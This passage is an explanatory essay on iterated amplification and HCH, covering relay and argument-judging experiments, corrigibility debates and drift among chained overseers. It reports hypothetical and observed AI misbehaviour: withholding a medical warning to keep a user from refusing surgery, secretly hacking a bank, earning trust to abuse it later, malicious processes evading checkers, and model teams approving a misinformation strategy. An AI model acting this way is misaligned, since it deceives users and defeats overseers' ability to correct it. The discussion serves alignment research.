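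Alex Zhu (2019), in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, accepts that people can check results like Ramanujan's in explicit steps. Mathematicians have proved nearly all of Ramanujan's roughly 3,900 results. But Zhu sees no reason to think that explicit steps could reproduce the intuitions that led Ramanujan to them.

Copies of H could solve the puzzle itself without any flash of insight. The two sums are equal when

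x² = n(n + 1)/2,

so 451 copies could each take one value of n from 50 to 500 and check whether the right-hand side is a square number. The copy with n = 288 would find that it is 204². This answers the question that the friend asked, but it doesn't reveal that the answers for streets of every length follow one pattern. Someone would have to suspect a pattern and look for it.

Wei Dai guessed that HCH would have to study a machine that reasons like Ramanujan, work out why its method succeeds, and then reason the same way. He thinks this is possible but doubts that HCH would have enough computing power. Christiano wants A to need only slightly more computing power than C. Understanding a tangled program might take far more, and the amount needed might grow faster than any fixed power of the program's size. It might also require new mathematics. A weaker option would be to limit HCH's computing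 power and have it reject any program it couldn't understand within that limit, which would be safer but would also reject useful programs.

Christiano replied that a universal reasoner may use an intuition simply because it works. If a machine's first thousand theorems all turn out to be true, that is a good reason to believe the next one. This becomes a problem when people rely on the machine for claims that nobody can check. The machine might always give true answers, or it might give true answers only when someone can check them. Both hypotheses predict the same thousand successes, so the evidence doesn't change their relative odds. Christiano would rely on the first being more plausible to begin with. Wei Dai answered that the second might still have a probability of almost 50%, which doesn't seem safe.

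Christiano agrees that a machine might be earning trust now to abuse it later. To rule that out, the overseer has to know what is going on inside the machine, which a perfect record of correct theorems doesn't show.

### Thinking has hidden steps

In *Intuition*, Rafael Harth argues that Ramanujan differs from other people only in degree. When you catch a ball, your brain predicts where it will land, and when you read "8 × 5", the answer appears. You don't observe the steps in either case. People call something intuition when they can't explain the result afterwards, but Harth thinks all thinking consists mostly of hidden steps.

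He uses the word "primitives" for the operations that a person's brain can do without conscious effort. Most people have one for 8 × 5. A chess master has primitives for judging a position at a glance, and Ramanujan had some that nobody else seems to have had. A tree of copies can combine H's primitives in new ways, but it can't split them. Harth thinks it can hardly add to them either, because people usually develop new ones through long experience.

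A popular estimate is that mastering a field takes 10,000 hours. Forty thousand copies of a person who each work for fifteen minutes put in the same number of hours, but each starts with the same brain and stops before learning much. They can use notes to pass on what they found, but not the ability to recognize a bad cornea at a glance.

If Harth is right, H needs the right abilities as well as good character. A kind, careful person with no feel for mathematics might never match a good mathematician, however many copies work together. Designers could use an expert or a team of experts as H, but they would have to know which primitives the work needs. Distillation doesn't remove this limit, because the trained model learns only from answers that the tree produced.

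Research on introspection supports part of this view. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements, and offer a plausible theory instead. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. None of them gave the pair's position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had mattered.

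The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon later argued that people give much better reports when they say what they are thinking during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards. These reports can include the thoughts that pass through H's mind, such as a half-finished sum, but not what produced those thoughts.

This matters for splitting questions because H will naturally split a judgement according to the reasons H would give for it. If those aren't the real reasons, the copies will follow a different procedure from H's own and may reach a different answer. That answer might be better. For example, if four copies each rated one pair of stockings without seeing the others, position couldn't influence them. But the split could also remove something useful that H relied on without knowing it.

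### Ten minutes each

Between September and November 2018, volunteers tested whether people could solve a problem in short, separate turns (Goldhaber and Evans, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*). A programmer spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle, then passed the code and a page of notes to another programmer who had never seen the puzzle. Working alone, one of these programmers would have taken between 20 and 90 minutes to solve each puzzle.

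The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four of them. One chain reached 41 players without solving its puzzle, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code that no player found in ten minutes. On another puzzle, the players' answer was wrong by only one part in a hundred million.

One player remembered opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. Turns went much better when an earlier player had set a self-contained task. For example, one puzzle needed a quick test for whether a number is prime, which a player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

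The volunteers solved only four of the forty puzzles, but they worked for just 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, which is within the range that one person would have needed. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone, and said that experience might improve it. Ought (2018) called Relay an exploratory project, and players didn't have to arrange their work as a tree of questions and answers.

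People can build on each other's code when they have plenty of time and can see all of it. The University of St Andrews' *No pain, no gain* describes an analysis of more than 21 million lines of code from 14 years of open programming contests. Most contestants copied the best solution so far and made a small improvement, while a few tried something radically new. Unlike a copy in a tree, each contestant could study a complete program for as long as they liked.

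### Judging an argument one step at a time

In 2019, Ought stopped asking people to solve problems in pieces and asked them to judge other people's answers in pieces instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that trees that produce answers had grown extremely large and that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. The change also lets somebody else look for a good way to split the question, whereas in iterated amplification H has to find it.

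In Ought's game, a judge had to decide what a music review said about an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each went to a new judge, who chose between the experts' answers in the same way.

Ought reported that it hadn't yet shown this to work reliably. It had expected players to discover good strategies as they competed, but most of the strategies they found suited only this game. One tree ran for more than two months and involved 22 people without reaching an answer.

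Ought (2020) ran a simpler experiment that produced quantitative results. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The argument passed only if every step passed.

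There were 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims, with about four steps each. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments and the best settings, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose these settings after seeing the results, and other settings did much worse:

| Rating used for each step | Rating needed to pass | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Correct overall |
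|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the lowest | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| A quarter of the way up from the lowest | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| The middle one | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

Someone who called every claim false would have been right 51% of the time. Ought concluded that the method can separate some good arguments from bad ones, but that it is brittle because judges disagreed so much about the same step. The results didn't show that four-step arguments worked better than one-step ones.

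The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations supporting it called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review could tell they were adults, but the evidence was too scattered for any short quotation to correct the impression. In other cases, a reviewer made it clear over a whole paragraph that a film was good without saying so. These judgements resemble translation, because the meaning comes from the passage as a whole.

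Judges also failed to notice when important evidence was missing, which contributed to eight of the nine false claims that passed under the middle row's settings. Ought suggested larger trees with easier steps, but the steps would have to be much easier. If judges wrongly reject one sound step in ten, an argument with four sound steps passes 66% of the time, while one with forty passes 1.5% of the time.

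### Are people simply bad at splitting problems?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks these results were predictable. In an essay he calls an uncharitable rant, he argues that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people has seen how badly people divide up intellectual work. A participant in the relay told him that the notes were mostly useless and usually one person would ignore them and solve the whole puzzle alone.

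Wentworth believes that good ways to divide a problem are rare and hard to find. For example, a business owner knows what she wants from a contract, and her lawyer knows the law. Both want a good contract, but Wentworth expects that a business owner who also knew the law would write a better one, because the owner and the lawyer each have information that the other doesn't know to ask for. Companies would pay a great deal for a general solution to this problem, and none exists. He grants that production lines and competitive markets divide work well. But a scheme for aligning AI has to divide almost every problem it is used on, and a single problem that can't be divided may be enough to ruin the result.

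An engineer in the discussion similarly said that, in his experience, ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but only if they keep explaining things to each other until they all understand most of the project. For example, the best solution to a problem with a laser is sometimes to change the software. If a hundred people each had a tenth of the time, none of them would know enough about the project to see that.

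Wei Dai, though sceptical of HCH himself, thinks Wentworth relies too heavily on the comparison with companies. Economists attribute many failures of large organizations to their members' differing interests, whereas copies of H want the same things. HCH can also use any number of coordinators for free. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who mostly shared a goal, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

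A story from a shared house supports Wentworth on this point. Early in the pandemic, the residents spent hours each week negotiating what everyone was allowed to do. Then they agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the others a fixed price for the risk, and the arguments mostly stopped. The residents had been honest and well-meaning all along, but they hadn't known what each activity was worth to the others, and the price supplied that information. Copies of one person would know each other's tastes, but they wouldn't know what another copy had just read.

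Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, is more optimistic. He thinks designers could develop a very elaborate system for working together and use it everywhere, because all the copies are the same model, which needs to learn the system only once. Teaching such a system to every employee of a large company would cost far too much. He had also expected the relay to go badly, estimating before anyone played that one of the harder puzzles would take more than 250 hours in ten-minute turns. He would have been significantly more optimistic about half-hour turns.

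The replies explain why a tree of copies might do better than a company, but nobody has shown that it does. Adding copies also doesn't easily answer Wentworth's contract example. If H doesn't know enough law to recognize a good lawyer, the copies don't either, and asking them which questions to ask may only produce a longer list with the same gaps.

### What language models add

Language models have become much better at working in small steps. In 2019, Ought trained GPT-2, an early model, to split up questions such as how much all the world's beards weigh, and its steps matched a person's 15% of the time. By 2025, copies of a language model could complete the million-move puzzle described earlier, though they were given the strategy.

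With translation, however, researchers in 2025 found no clear evidence that dividing up the work improved the result. They asked language models to translate in stages, much as a human translator might, but simply asking the models to "translate again" worked better. This suggests a model can have a skill that doesn't benefit from explicit steps, as Wei Dai had suggested human translators do. We can't infer from this how H's copies would do, because the models could still see the whole text and H's copies couldn't.

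A model's success at splitting a task also doesn't show that a person could have split it the same way. A model might suggest sub-questions that H would never have thought of, which could make up for some of the weaknesses in Ought's experiments. But H would then have to judge whether the model had left out anything important, and the judges of the film reviews overlooked missing evidence more often than anything else.

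## Can a group of well-meaning overseers end up working against the user?

The copies of H can end up working against the user even if nobody attacks the tree and H leaves nothing out when splitting a question. Christiano gives an example with only two questions. One copy answers "What does the user want?" by describing the user's values. A second copy reads the description and answers "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Both copies are honest, and a helpful assistant might well ask both questions, but Christiano considers the combination incorrigible.

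In the eye-surgery case, suppose the first copy reports that the man wants to get rid of his glasses and doesn't mind small risks. The second copy takes this as given and scores surgery at 10 and glasses at 0. It also predicts a 30% chance that he'll refuse surgery if someone warns him about dry eyes. Recommending surgery with a warning then scores 7 on average, and recommending it without one scores 10, so the highest-scoring behaviour is to say nothing about dry eyes.

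Neither copy set out to deceive the user. The description was only a guess, but the second copy treats it as the goal, so it counts any attempt by the user to correct it as a loss.

In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a commenter suggested that the problem arises when the second copy understands the user better than the first did. The second copy can then foresee that the user would object to the description, and keep him from finding out about it. The commenter wondered whether the combination would be safe if both copies understood the user equally well, or if the second one optimized only mildly. Christiano thought neither change would make it safe, and that the second question will never be reliably corrigible, even with a very good model of the user.

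### Asking a different question

Christiano would have the second copy ask what it should do, given that the description is its best guess about the user's values. This small change in the question makes the copy consider what happens if the guess is wrong. Suppose a man who would refuse surgery after a warning would really score it at −20, because he would hate having dry eyes. The 30% chance that he would refuse is then a 30% chance that the description is wrong.

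| What the copy asks | Recommend surgery without a warning | Warn him and let him choose |
|---|---|---|
| What is best according to the description? | 10 | 7 |
| What should I do, if the description is my best guess? | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |

Warning him is now the better choice, because his reaction tells the copy something about what he wants.

Wei Dai had assumed that the description would already include this kind of uncertainty, since leaving it out seemed too obvious a mistake. Christiano answered that uncertainty isn't enough, because the copy also has to know that the values are supposed to be the user's. Otherwise it can't tell whose reactions matter. And if it works backwards from a goal and finds that the next step is to make sure the user can't stop it, it has to recognize that the step is bad.

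Christiano's other example is making toast. A copy shouldn't ask for the fastest way to make the user toast, because the fastest way might involve, say, switching off the smoke alarm, and nothing in the question rules that out. It could ask for the fastest way to make toast corrigibly, or for the fastest way together with its pros and cons. The copy that answers should work out the pros and cons while it devises the method, because a reviewer who sees only the finished plan might not realize what one of the steps is for.

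H would have to include a condition like this in every question sent down the tree. Christiano thinks this looks doable but isn't sure. He expects the tree would have to be bigger to perform equally well.

These distinctions are easy to miss. Wei Dai misunderstood the two-question example and guessed that more than 80% of readers had too, and Christiano suspected that people would also misunderstand his clarification. If specialists misread a paragraph about how to split a question safely, an overseer could misread instructions on the same subject.

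### Teams that lose sight of the rules

Wei Dai asked why the AI should be called unaligned and H aligned if a single H would make the same mistake after thinking for long enough. Christiano replied that a long computation can be unaligned even if an aligned person carries it out, for the same reason that a large organization of aligned people can be. In the surgery example, the fault is in the step from the first question to the second, so replacing either copy with a kinder person wouldn't fix it.

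Something similar happens in teams of language models. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same model 12 tasks, either alone or as a team with different roles. In each task, unethical choices could bring better business results. For example, one client wanted to make a regional bank more profitable, which a real company had tried to do through discriminatory lending. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals but followed the model's published ethical guidelines less closely. People rated the ethics of 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams. On average, they gave the teams' proposals 0.38 out of 1 and the single agents' proposals 0.72. Single agents also refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap in ethics scores from an automated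 grader.

The teams' records suggest why. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering ethics. The narrow specialists ignored emails from the worried agents and then stopped writing to them. In a software task, one agent proposed a strategy that would spread as much misinformation as possible. Another agent approved it, even though it had written a more balanced program itself. As with the toast, whoever split the task left a condition out of the smaller jobs.

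The effect depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and almost disappeared on a hospital task, but it didn't shrink on a task about recommending news. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for the GPT models they tried. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that studies like this one don't establish that each agent was perfectly aligned to begin with, so some of the teams' bad behaviour may have come from flaws that a single agent also had but showed less often.

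A good structure can also make a group more reliable than its members. In *Artificial Organisations* (2026), one agent wrote a document, a second checked its facts against the sources, and a third judged the argument without seeing the sources. When the researchers gave this team an impossible task, it first tried to make up the material. Over five rounds of criticism, it moved towards refusing and suggesting alternatives, although nobody had told it to. This is one case, but it supports Christiano's hope that designers can change how the copies work together if well-meaning copies aren't enough.

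### Wei Dai's dilemma

A copy that receives the question about toast still has to know what "corrigibly" means. Wei Dai doubts that a copy that sees only a few words at a time could know this. His argument has five steps:

1. H's sense of how to be helpful makes a difference only if H uses it while interpreting a request and splitting it into tasks.
2. Much of this sense is tacit. H draws on a lifetime of dealing with people to guess what the user means, and balances the request against the user's values and the need to keep the user in control. H can't write down how.
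3. H can use this knowledge only on the kind of input H learned it from, which is a whole request with its background. A copy that sees a small piece can't use it, just as it couldn't use H's skill at translation.
4. A copy that sees a large piece can use it, but an attack might fit into that piece.
5. The copies could learn how to be helpful from people outside the tree instead. But long conversations might corrupt those people, and short ones would leave out much of what they know.

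Wei Dai concluded that there was no clear way to learn corrigibility safely. He expected copies that see only small pieces to take requests too literally. If the man asks whether surgery is "worth it", for example, he might mean the money or the risk. A copy with little feel for language might choose one meaning without noticing the other.

He also questioned what the copies would contribute. If each copy only carries out literal instructions, and the system has to learn about helpfulness from outside anyway, it might as well use ordinary machine learning from the start.

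### Mistakes and betrayals

Christiano's main reply is that corrigibility requires less than Wei Dai supposed. In Wei Dai's example, he asks an AI to make money for him, and it secretly hacks into his bank, not knowing that this is against his morals. Christiano calls this a failure of competence. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI hid what it was doing because it knew that Wei Dai would otherwise correct it. That would mean deliberately acting against the user, so Christiano thinks a system could avoid it much more reliably than it could avoid every misunderstanding.

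On this view, the third step of Wei Dai's argument shows that copies that see only small pieces may be clumsy helpers, but not that they'll turn against anyone. Wei Dai later added a note to his post saying that he had used "corrigibility" differently from Christiano. Christiano called the post a reasonable response to his published writing on corrigibility, and a reasonable but not decisive objection to his latest ideas about amplification.

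One commenter draws the line differently, between corrigible intent and corrigible consequences. A system has corrigible intent if it isn't deliberately working towards a bad outcome, and corrigible consequences if its actions leave the user in control. The commenter thinks iterated amplification has to guarantee corrigible intent even in the worst case. Nobody can guarantee corrigible consequences, because no system with limited knowledge can foresee everything. Suppose the user doesn't mind the hacking as long as he stays out of jail. If the AI underestimates the police and he is jailed, he loses control of his life even though the AI was trying to do what he wanted.

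The same commenter thought that Wei Dai's original bank case was a failure of intent after all. The AI made a rough guess about the user's morals and then optimized the guess too hard, much like the second copy in the surgery example. An overseer can avoid this without knowing the user's morals, as long as they know that optimizing a rough guess is dangerous. They can learn this in advance, so this knowledge is a better candidate for a guarantee than a full understanding of the user.

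It may be impossible to ensure both enough competence and safe intentions. Copies that see more should be more competent, but their intentions are harder to guarantee. If the copies see very little, their intentions may be safe while the system is too incompetent to keep the user in control. The commenter wasn't sure any point in between would be good enough.

Good intentions also help less if the system can't tell which decisions are serious enough to check with the user. Another commenter compared this to a founder handing a company to a well-meaning manager who has no feel for what makes the company work. Christiano thinks simple signs, such as whether a decision is irreversible or uses a lot of resources, usually show when to ask. In the surgery case, a copy can see that the operation can't be undone and that the man should make the choice himself, even without knowing how he would feel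 about dry eyes. Wei Dai was less confident, because nobody knows which abilities a tree of copies with small inputs would lack.

### Does corrigibility repair itself?

Christiano can tolerate failures of competence because he hopes that a corrigible system will help people fix them. He calls the set of starting points from which this would work a "basin of attraction". In the discussion with Wei Dai, he says researchers still have to make systems that reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour, find out whether this creates such a basin, and make the systems competent enough to start inside it.

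Whether errors shrink depends on why the AI accepts correction. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano describes an AI that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it believes it shares with its overseer. If the goals differ slightly, a correction becomes an obstacle to the AI's goals, and the AI and the overseer become opponents. He prefers an AI that follows people's short-term preferences, meaning what they would want to happen in the near future if they had a long time to think about it (*act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*). These include not wanting their AI to mislead them, and an AI can predict that without knowing everything else they value.

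In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) doubts that aiming for corrigibility avoids the need to work out what people value. He imagines an ageing billionaire deciding how to divide his money between his grandnephews while his valet brings him the family photo albums. The valet can change the will by choosing which photos are on top. A fair selection sounds corrigible, but the billionaire might say he cares only about kindness when he also likes flattery, or he might want to decide as he would have in his prime but misremember what he was like then. Armstrong argues that the valet can't tell which selection is fair without settling what the billionaire really values.

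Christiano suggests asking the AI what it is trying to achieve. If it says it is trying to change his beliefs, he can tell it to stop. If it hides this, further questions will force it to tell more and more lies, a much more blatant failure than one pleasant, slanted conversation. Armstrong replies that the valet could truthfully say he was helping the billionaire write his will.

In Wei Dai's counterexample, an AI openly offers to explain the arguments for and against some moral view. It doesn't deceive the user, but it gives certain kinds of argument slightly too much weight, and the user ends up convinced of something false. The user now wants what the AI recommends, and so sees nothing to correct.

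Christiano accepts that the basin can move. He wants the AI to influence people's values only in the ways they want, and he treats the remaining risk of honest moral error as a separate, lower-priority problem. Wei Dai worries that small errors about how people want their values to change could snowball. He later asked in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) how anyone could find out whether such a basin exists. For iterated amplification, Wei Dai's worry applies to H as well as the user, because H reads the model's messages in every round.

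More recent criticism concerns the repairs. Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, compares AI developers to people who build a new kind of ship and can test it only on a lake. They can find and fix leaks there, but passing every test on the lake doesn't show that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Shipbuilders can calculate what a storm does to a hull, but AI developers have no comparable theory. Developers can also train against examples of bad behaviour until it disappears, but this may remove the evidence and leave the cause in place.

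One of Gillen's examples fits iterated amplification closely. An AI might consider what its overseer would say, but only when it believes the overseer knows more than it does. Early on, this looks just like deference. After many rounds, the AI knows more than H about almost everything, so the habit no longer has any effect.

A reader asked why the AI couldn't report such a change as it began. Gillen agreed that it might if the change was gradual, but he thinks many changes happen quickly once an AI turns its attention to them. Another reader pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages, which gives a pastor time to step in. Gillen accepted that this can sometimes work and that every repair improves the odds a little, but he thinks the whole approach will almost certainly fail. He bases that estimate on imagining ways an AI could pass every test and still go wrong, and he admits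 that looking for such cases can make the risk seem larger than it is.

His argument persuaded one of the idea's defenders. In *0. CAST*, Harms (2024) had argued that an AI whose only goal is corrigibility would help its makers correct it even if it wasn't perfectly corrigible yet. Harms still prefers this goal to the alternatives, but now thinks the image of a basin makes the process seem less fragile than it is. An AI that behaves almost corrigibly might need a completely different design to become fully corrigible, so small improvements may not get it there. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, essentially nobody had tested the proposal in practice.

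### What H would have to know

Christiano says H needs more than good sense to avoid the two-question mistake. H has to understand which kinds of optimization make a system incorrigible, and not introduce them. He thinks a person today might manage this by being paranoid, but his optimism depends on researchers working out the theory first.

A commenter proposed a manual for H, the human overseer, with a checklist for behaving corrigibly that includes ways people might misread a question after it has been split. A community of researchers could spend years on the manual and then teach it to H, even if each copy of H had only minutes to use it. Testers could also try to trick the overseers into mistakes before training began.

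Wei Dai objected that if the manual has to explain in tiny steps how to understand a user, writing it is as hard as writing a computer program to do the same thing, and the designers could use the program instead. Christiano answered that amplification could still help by turning a working but hopelessly slow program into a model fast enough to compete. People can also do more with small inputs than a hand-written program can. Christiano agreed that a small set of basic skills won't include reliably spotting every ambiguity, but he hoped the tree could get better at this as it grows.

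This is mostly a theory of safe reasoning rather than of H's brain. The second copy in the surgery example goes wrong because it treats a guess as a goal, and that mistake would cause the same failure whoever H was. Studying optimization could produce a rule against treating guesses as goals, without any psychology. Designers would still need evidence that H follows the rule. They could give H a thousand descriptions of what different users want and count how often H tells another copy to satisfy the description without mentioning that it might be wrong.

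## Do exchanges between copies drift toward human biases?

A copy of H mostly reads what other copies of H have written. If each copy changes a message slightly in the same direction, the changes can add up to a message that no single copy would have written. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, argues that this could spoil HCH's answers even if every copy is honest and nobody attacks the tree.

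He begins with a scene from a Harry Potter fan story. Harry wants to use time travel to find two numbers whose product is 181,429. He plans to open a note from his future self. If the numbers on it have the right product, he'll copy them onto a new note, and if they don't, he'll write down the next pair to try. Either way, he'll take the new note back in time. Only the right pair would lead him to write the same pair again, so he expects to find it on the note. Instead he finds the words "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME" in shaky handwriting. He is so frightened that he copies them out with a shaky hand and sends them back.

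Harry had worked out how he would respond to numbers but not to a warning. A finite tree of copies doesn't loop back in time, but a message can last in it for the same reason Harry's did, which is its effect on the reader.

### Messages that lead to more of the same

Steiner calls a set of messages an attractor if a person who reads any message in the set will reply with a message that is also in the set. The set has to be small compared with all possible messages. If the person writes nothing when asked nothing, the blank message is an attractor by itself. Very sad text might be another, if reading it makes the person write sadly. Some attractors could be good, since a carefully reasoned answer may encourage its reader to reason carefully too.

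People rarely pass a message on exactly, so an attractor lasts only if the errors get corrected along the way. Suppose a pattern of flashing lights made anyone who saw it reproduce it. One wrong flash might stop it from working, and the next person would have nothing to pass on. But a sad letter with one cheerful sentence is still sad, and the reply will probably be sad throughout. Steiner therefore expects lasting attractors to look like ordinary human nature, "just turned up to 11".

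Attractors don't need an adversary, because people drift into them by behaving normally, whereas somebody usually has to search for an attack. But a small change to how the copies work might remove an attractor, while removing every possible attack is almost impossible.

Steiner suggests a few things that might spread among copies of H. One is a way of framing the problem. If the first copy treats eye surgery as a question about risk, the copies below will probably do the same, though they would just as easily have treated it as a question about how much the man dislikes his glasses. An idea that seems important to pass on might also spread, such as a convincing argument that the copies should be working on something else, or an apparent solution to the whole problem. An emotional tone could spread too. A joke or a seductive conspiracy theory might lead H to break a sensible rule about what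 to pass on, a little more each time.

Only the last of these is clearly bad, but Steiner expects them all to make answers worse. The patterns that last longest will last because they suit human psychology, and good reasoning may have little to do with it. He also doubts that any single "good reasoning" attractor would suit every question.

He thinks this matters most for philosophy. Suppose H knows that H might be stuck in an unproductive way of thinking, and asks the copies for arguments that could change H's mind. The copies are most likely to return arguments that spread well among people like H. If H ignores them, H stays stuck, but if H is open to them, H may change for bad reasons.

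### Questions go down and answers come up

The mathematics of attractors usually deals with iterated functions, where you apply the same rule repeatedly to its own output. HCH doesn't quite fit this pattern, because each copy's answer depends on both the question from above and the answers from below. Steiner points out that only the chain of first questions fits. Let g(Q) be the first sub-question H writes after reading Q, before any answers arrive. The copy who receives g(Q) then writes g(g(Q)), and so on down the tree.

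This chain of questions has to end. It never will if H responds to a question about malaria vaccines by asking about malaria drugs, and to a question about malaria drugs by asking about vaccines. Designers need a way to prevent such loops anyway. But a chain that ends can still drift toward an attractor, as when each copy asks a sadder question than the last until one answers without asking another.

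The answers matter more to the user, but it is harder to say whether they have attractors. H probably won't write a sad comparison of two clinics' prices just because one sub-answer was sad. Steiner therefore defines a probable attractor as a set of messages that usually leads H to write more of the same, whatever else H is reading. A tone with a 90% chance of persisting through each step has a 35% chance of persisting through ten, while a 99% chance at each step gives a 90% chance over ten.

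Someone in the discussion found a true iterated function by looking at the whole system. If messages have a maximum length, fₙ is a finite table with one answer for every possible question, and amplification turns it into the table for fₙ₊₁. The number of possible tables is finite, so the sequence must eventually repeat if H always responds the same way to the same messages. It might settle on one table or cycle between several. Steiner was more interested in which features of the answers H reads also appear in the answer H writes.

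Steiner calls much of this speculation. The idea won't help much in predicting HCH's answers if HCH has an enormous number of tiny attractors, or if the tree is too shallow for messages to reach an attractor.

### Patterns that are good at spreading

Christiano also worries that because copies repeat only some of what they read, the group will, over many steps, select for whatever people like to repeat.

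Each copy's preference can compound into a much larger bias than any copy has. Suppose that at each of ten levels, copies keep a vivid story about a patient 60% of the time and a dull statistic 40% of the time. If the bottom of the tree contains equal numbers of both, about 58 stories (1.5¹⁰) will reach the top for every statistic.

Christiano's main concern, which he discusses in *Universality and consequentialism within HCH* (2019), is that selection could produce patterns that act like agents with their own goals. Rohin Shah explains in the Alignment Newsletter that selection among the ideas of 10¹⁰⁰ people should be much stronger than the selection that produced humans, so its results could be dangerous.

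As a defence, Christiano proposes that HCH check its own work. Before a copy returns an answer, a checking system looks for the best argument that something went wrong in the work behind it, then decides whether to reject the answer in light of that argument. It runs this check three times and takes a majority vote. The checkers have their own filtered assistants and treat the work they inspect as untrusted.

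Suppose a computation has a chance ε of becoming malicious, and checking it takes k times as much work. Each check then has about a kε chance of becoming malicious too. Shah estimates that the chance of a malicious computation going undetected is about k²ε². If ε is one in a million and k is ten, that chance is about one in ten billion.

This works for random failures, but a pattern that appeals to every copy is a systematic error. The hope is that if HCH is universal, meaning it knows whatever a slightly less powerful computation knows, it will also know how the harmful pattern works. Shah said he didn't understand this part of the argument well and wanted a concrete example of how a malicious process could run on top of humans who see only safe inputs. A framing that seems natural to H would be even harder to catch, because there is no plan for the checkers to discover.

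A model that learns to predict H makes fewer mistakes when H is easy to predict, so if its outputs also affect what H reads next, training could also select for messages that make H more predictable. Steiner thinks designers may need to collect a large share of their training data from real people to prevent this, which would be expensive.

### Stories and lines passed from person to person

Psychologists have studied this kind of drift for almost a century. In *Remembering* (1932), Frederic Bartlett described an experiment he called serial reproduction. One person read a story and later wrote it down from memory, the next person read that version and did the same, and so on.

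Bartlett's best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story unfamiliar to his English participants. It became shorter and more conventional as they passed it on. They dropped details that made little sense to them or replaced them with familiar ones. Canoes, for example, became boats. In another chain, a drawing of an owl gradually turned into a cat.

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) used a simpler task that made the drift easier to measure. Participants saw pairs of bars and learned to predict the length of one bar from the length of the other. Each person's predictions became the examples for the next person in a chain of nine. Some chains started with examples in which the second bar got longer as the first did. Others started with the opposite relationship, a U-shaped curve, or random pairs.

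Most chains ended with the two bars getting longer together, whatever the first person had seen, and many reached that pattern within a few people. The participants were trying to learn the examples, not to give an opinion about how bars usually behave. But where the examples left room for doubt, people relied on what they expected, and the next person learned from their answers.

### Why a chain can forget where it started

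Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved a theorem that explains this. Suppose everyone in a chain has the same prior, meaning the same beliefs about how likely each hypothesis is before seeing any evidence. Each person reads a message d and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence. They then pick a hypothesis h at random, with probability equal to how likely they now think it is, and write a message that fits it.

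The chance that one person's hypothesis h leads the next person to h′ is

T(h′ | h) = Σ P(d | h) P(h′ | d),

where the sum covers every possible message d. Now suppose that the chance of finding each hypothesis at some point in the chain is the same as its prior probability. Messages then occur as often as the prior predicts, so the chance that the next person picks h′ is

Σ P(d) P(h′ | d) = P(h′),

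which is the prior again. Once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. As long as any hypothesis can eventually lead to any other, the chain also approaches the prior from every starting point. In the long run, the first message makes no difference.

Suppose H can frame the eye-surgery question as being about risk (A) or about how much the man dislikes glasses (B). H's prior is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and each framing produces its own typical message 80% of the time. If the chain starts with B, the next copy probably receives a B message, and gives A a probability of 0.368 after reading it. There is also a 20% chance of an A message, after which the probability is 0.903. The overall chance that the next copy adopts A is

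0.8 × 0.368 + 0.2 × 0.903 = 0.475.

The same calculation gives the later steps:

| Steps from B | Chance of framing A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 0.677 |
| Many | 0.7 |

After three steps, the copies are almost as likely to think about risk as they would be if they had been told nothing, even though none of them reasoned badly.

Clearer messages slow this down. If each framing produces its typical message 99% of the time, the chance of A is only 9% after three steps and 27% after ten, but it still approaches 70% as the steps continue.

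The result also depends on how people choose. If H always adopts the likelier framing instead of picking in proportion to the probabilities, the chain can exaggerate the bias. Suppose H has a 70% preference for A, and messages are vague enough that they match their framing only 60% of the time. After a B message, H still gives A a probability of 0.61, so every copy adopts A. But if messages match their framing 80% of the time, the same way of choosing produces each framing half the time. To predict where a chain will end, designers would have to know how H chooses as well as what H expects. They could also run the chain and observe the result, which requires no theory of H.

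### What language models do when they talk to themselves

Language models make long chains easy to run. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) started 50-step chains from 20 human-written texts. They used six models and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They ran each combination of text, model and instruction five times, for a total of 1,800 chains.

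They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were, and fitted a straight line to predict the final value from the initial one:

final value = I + s × initial value.

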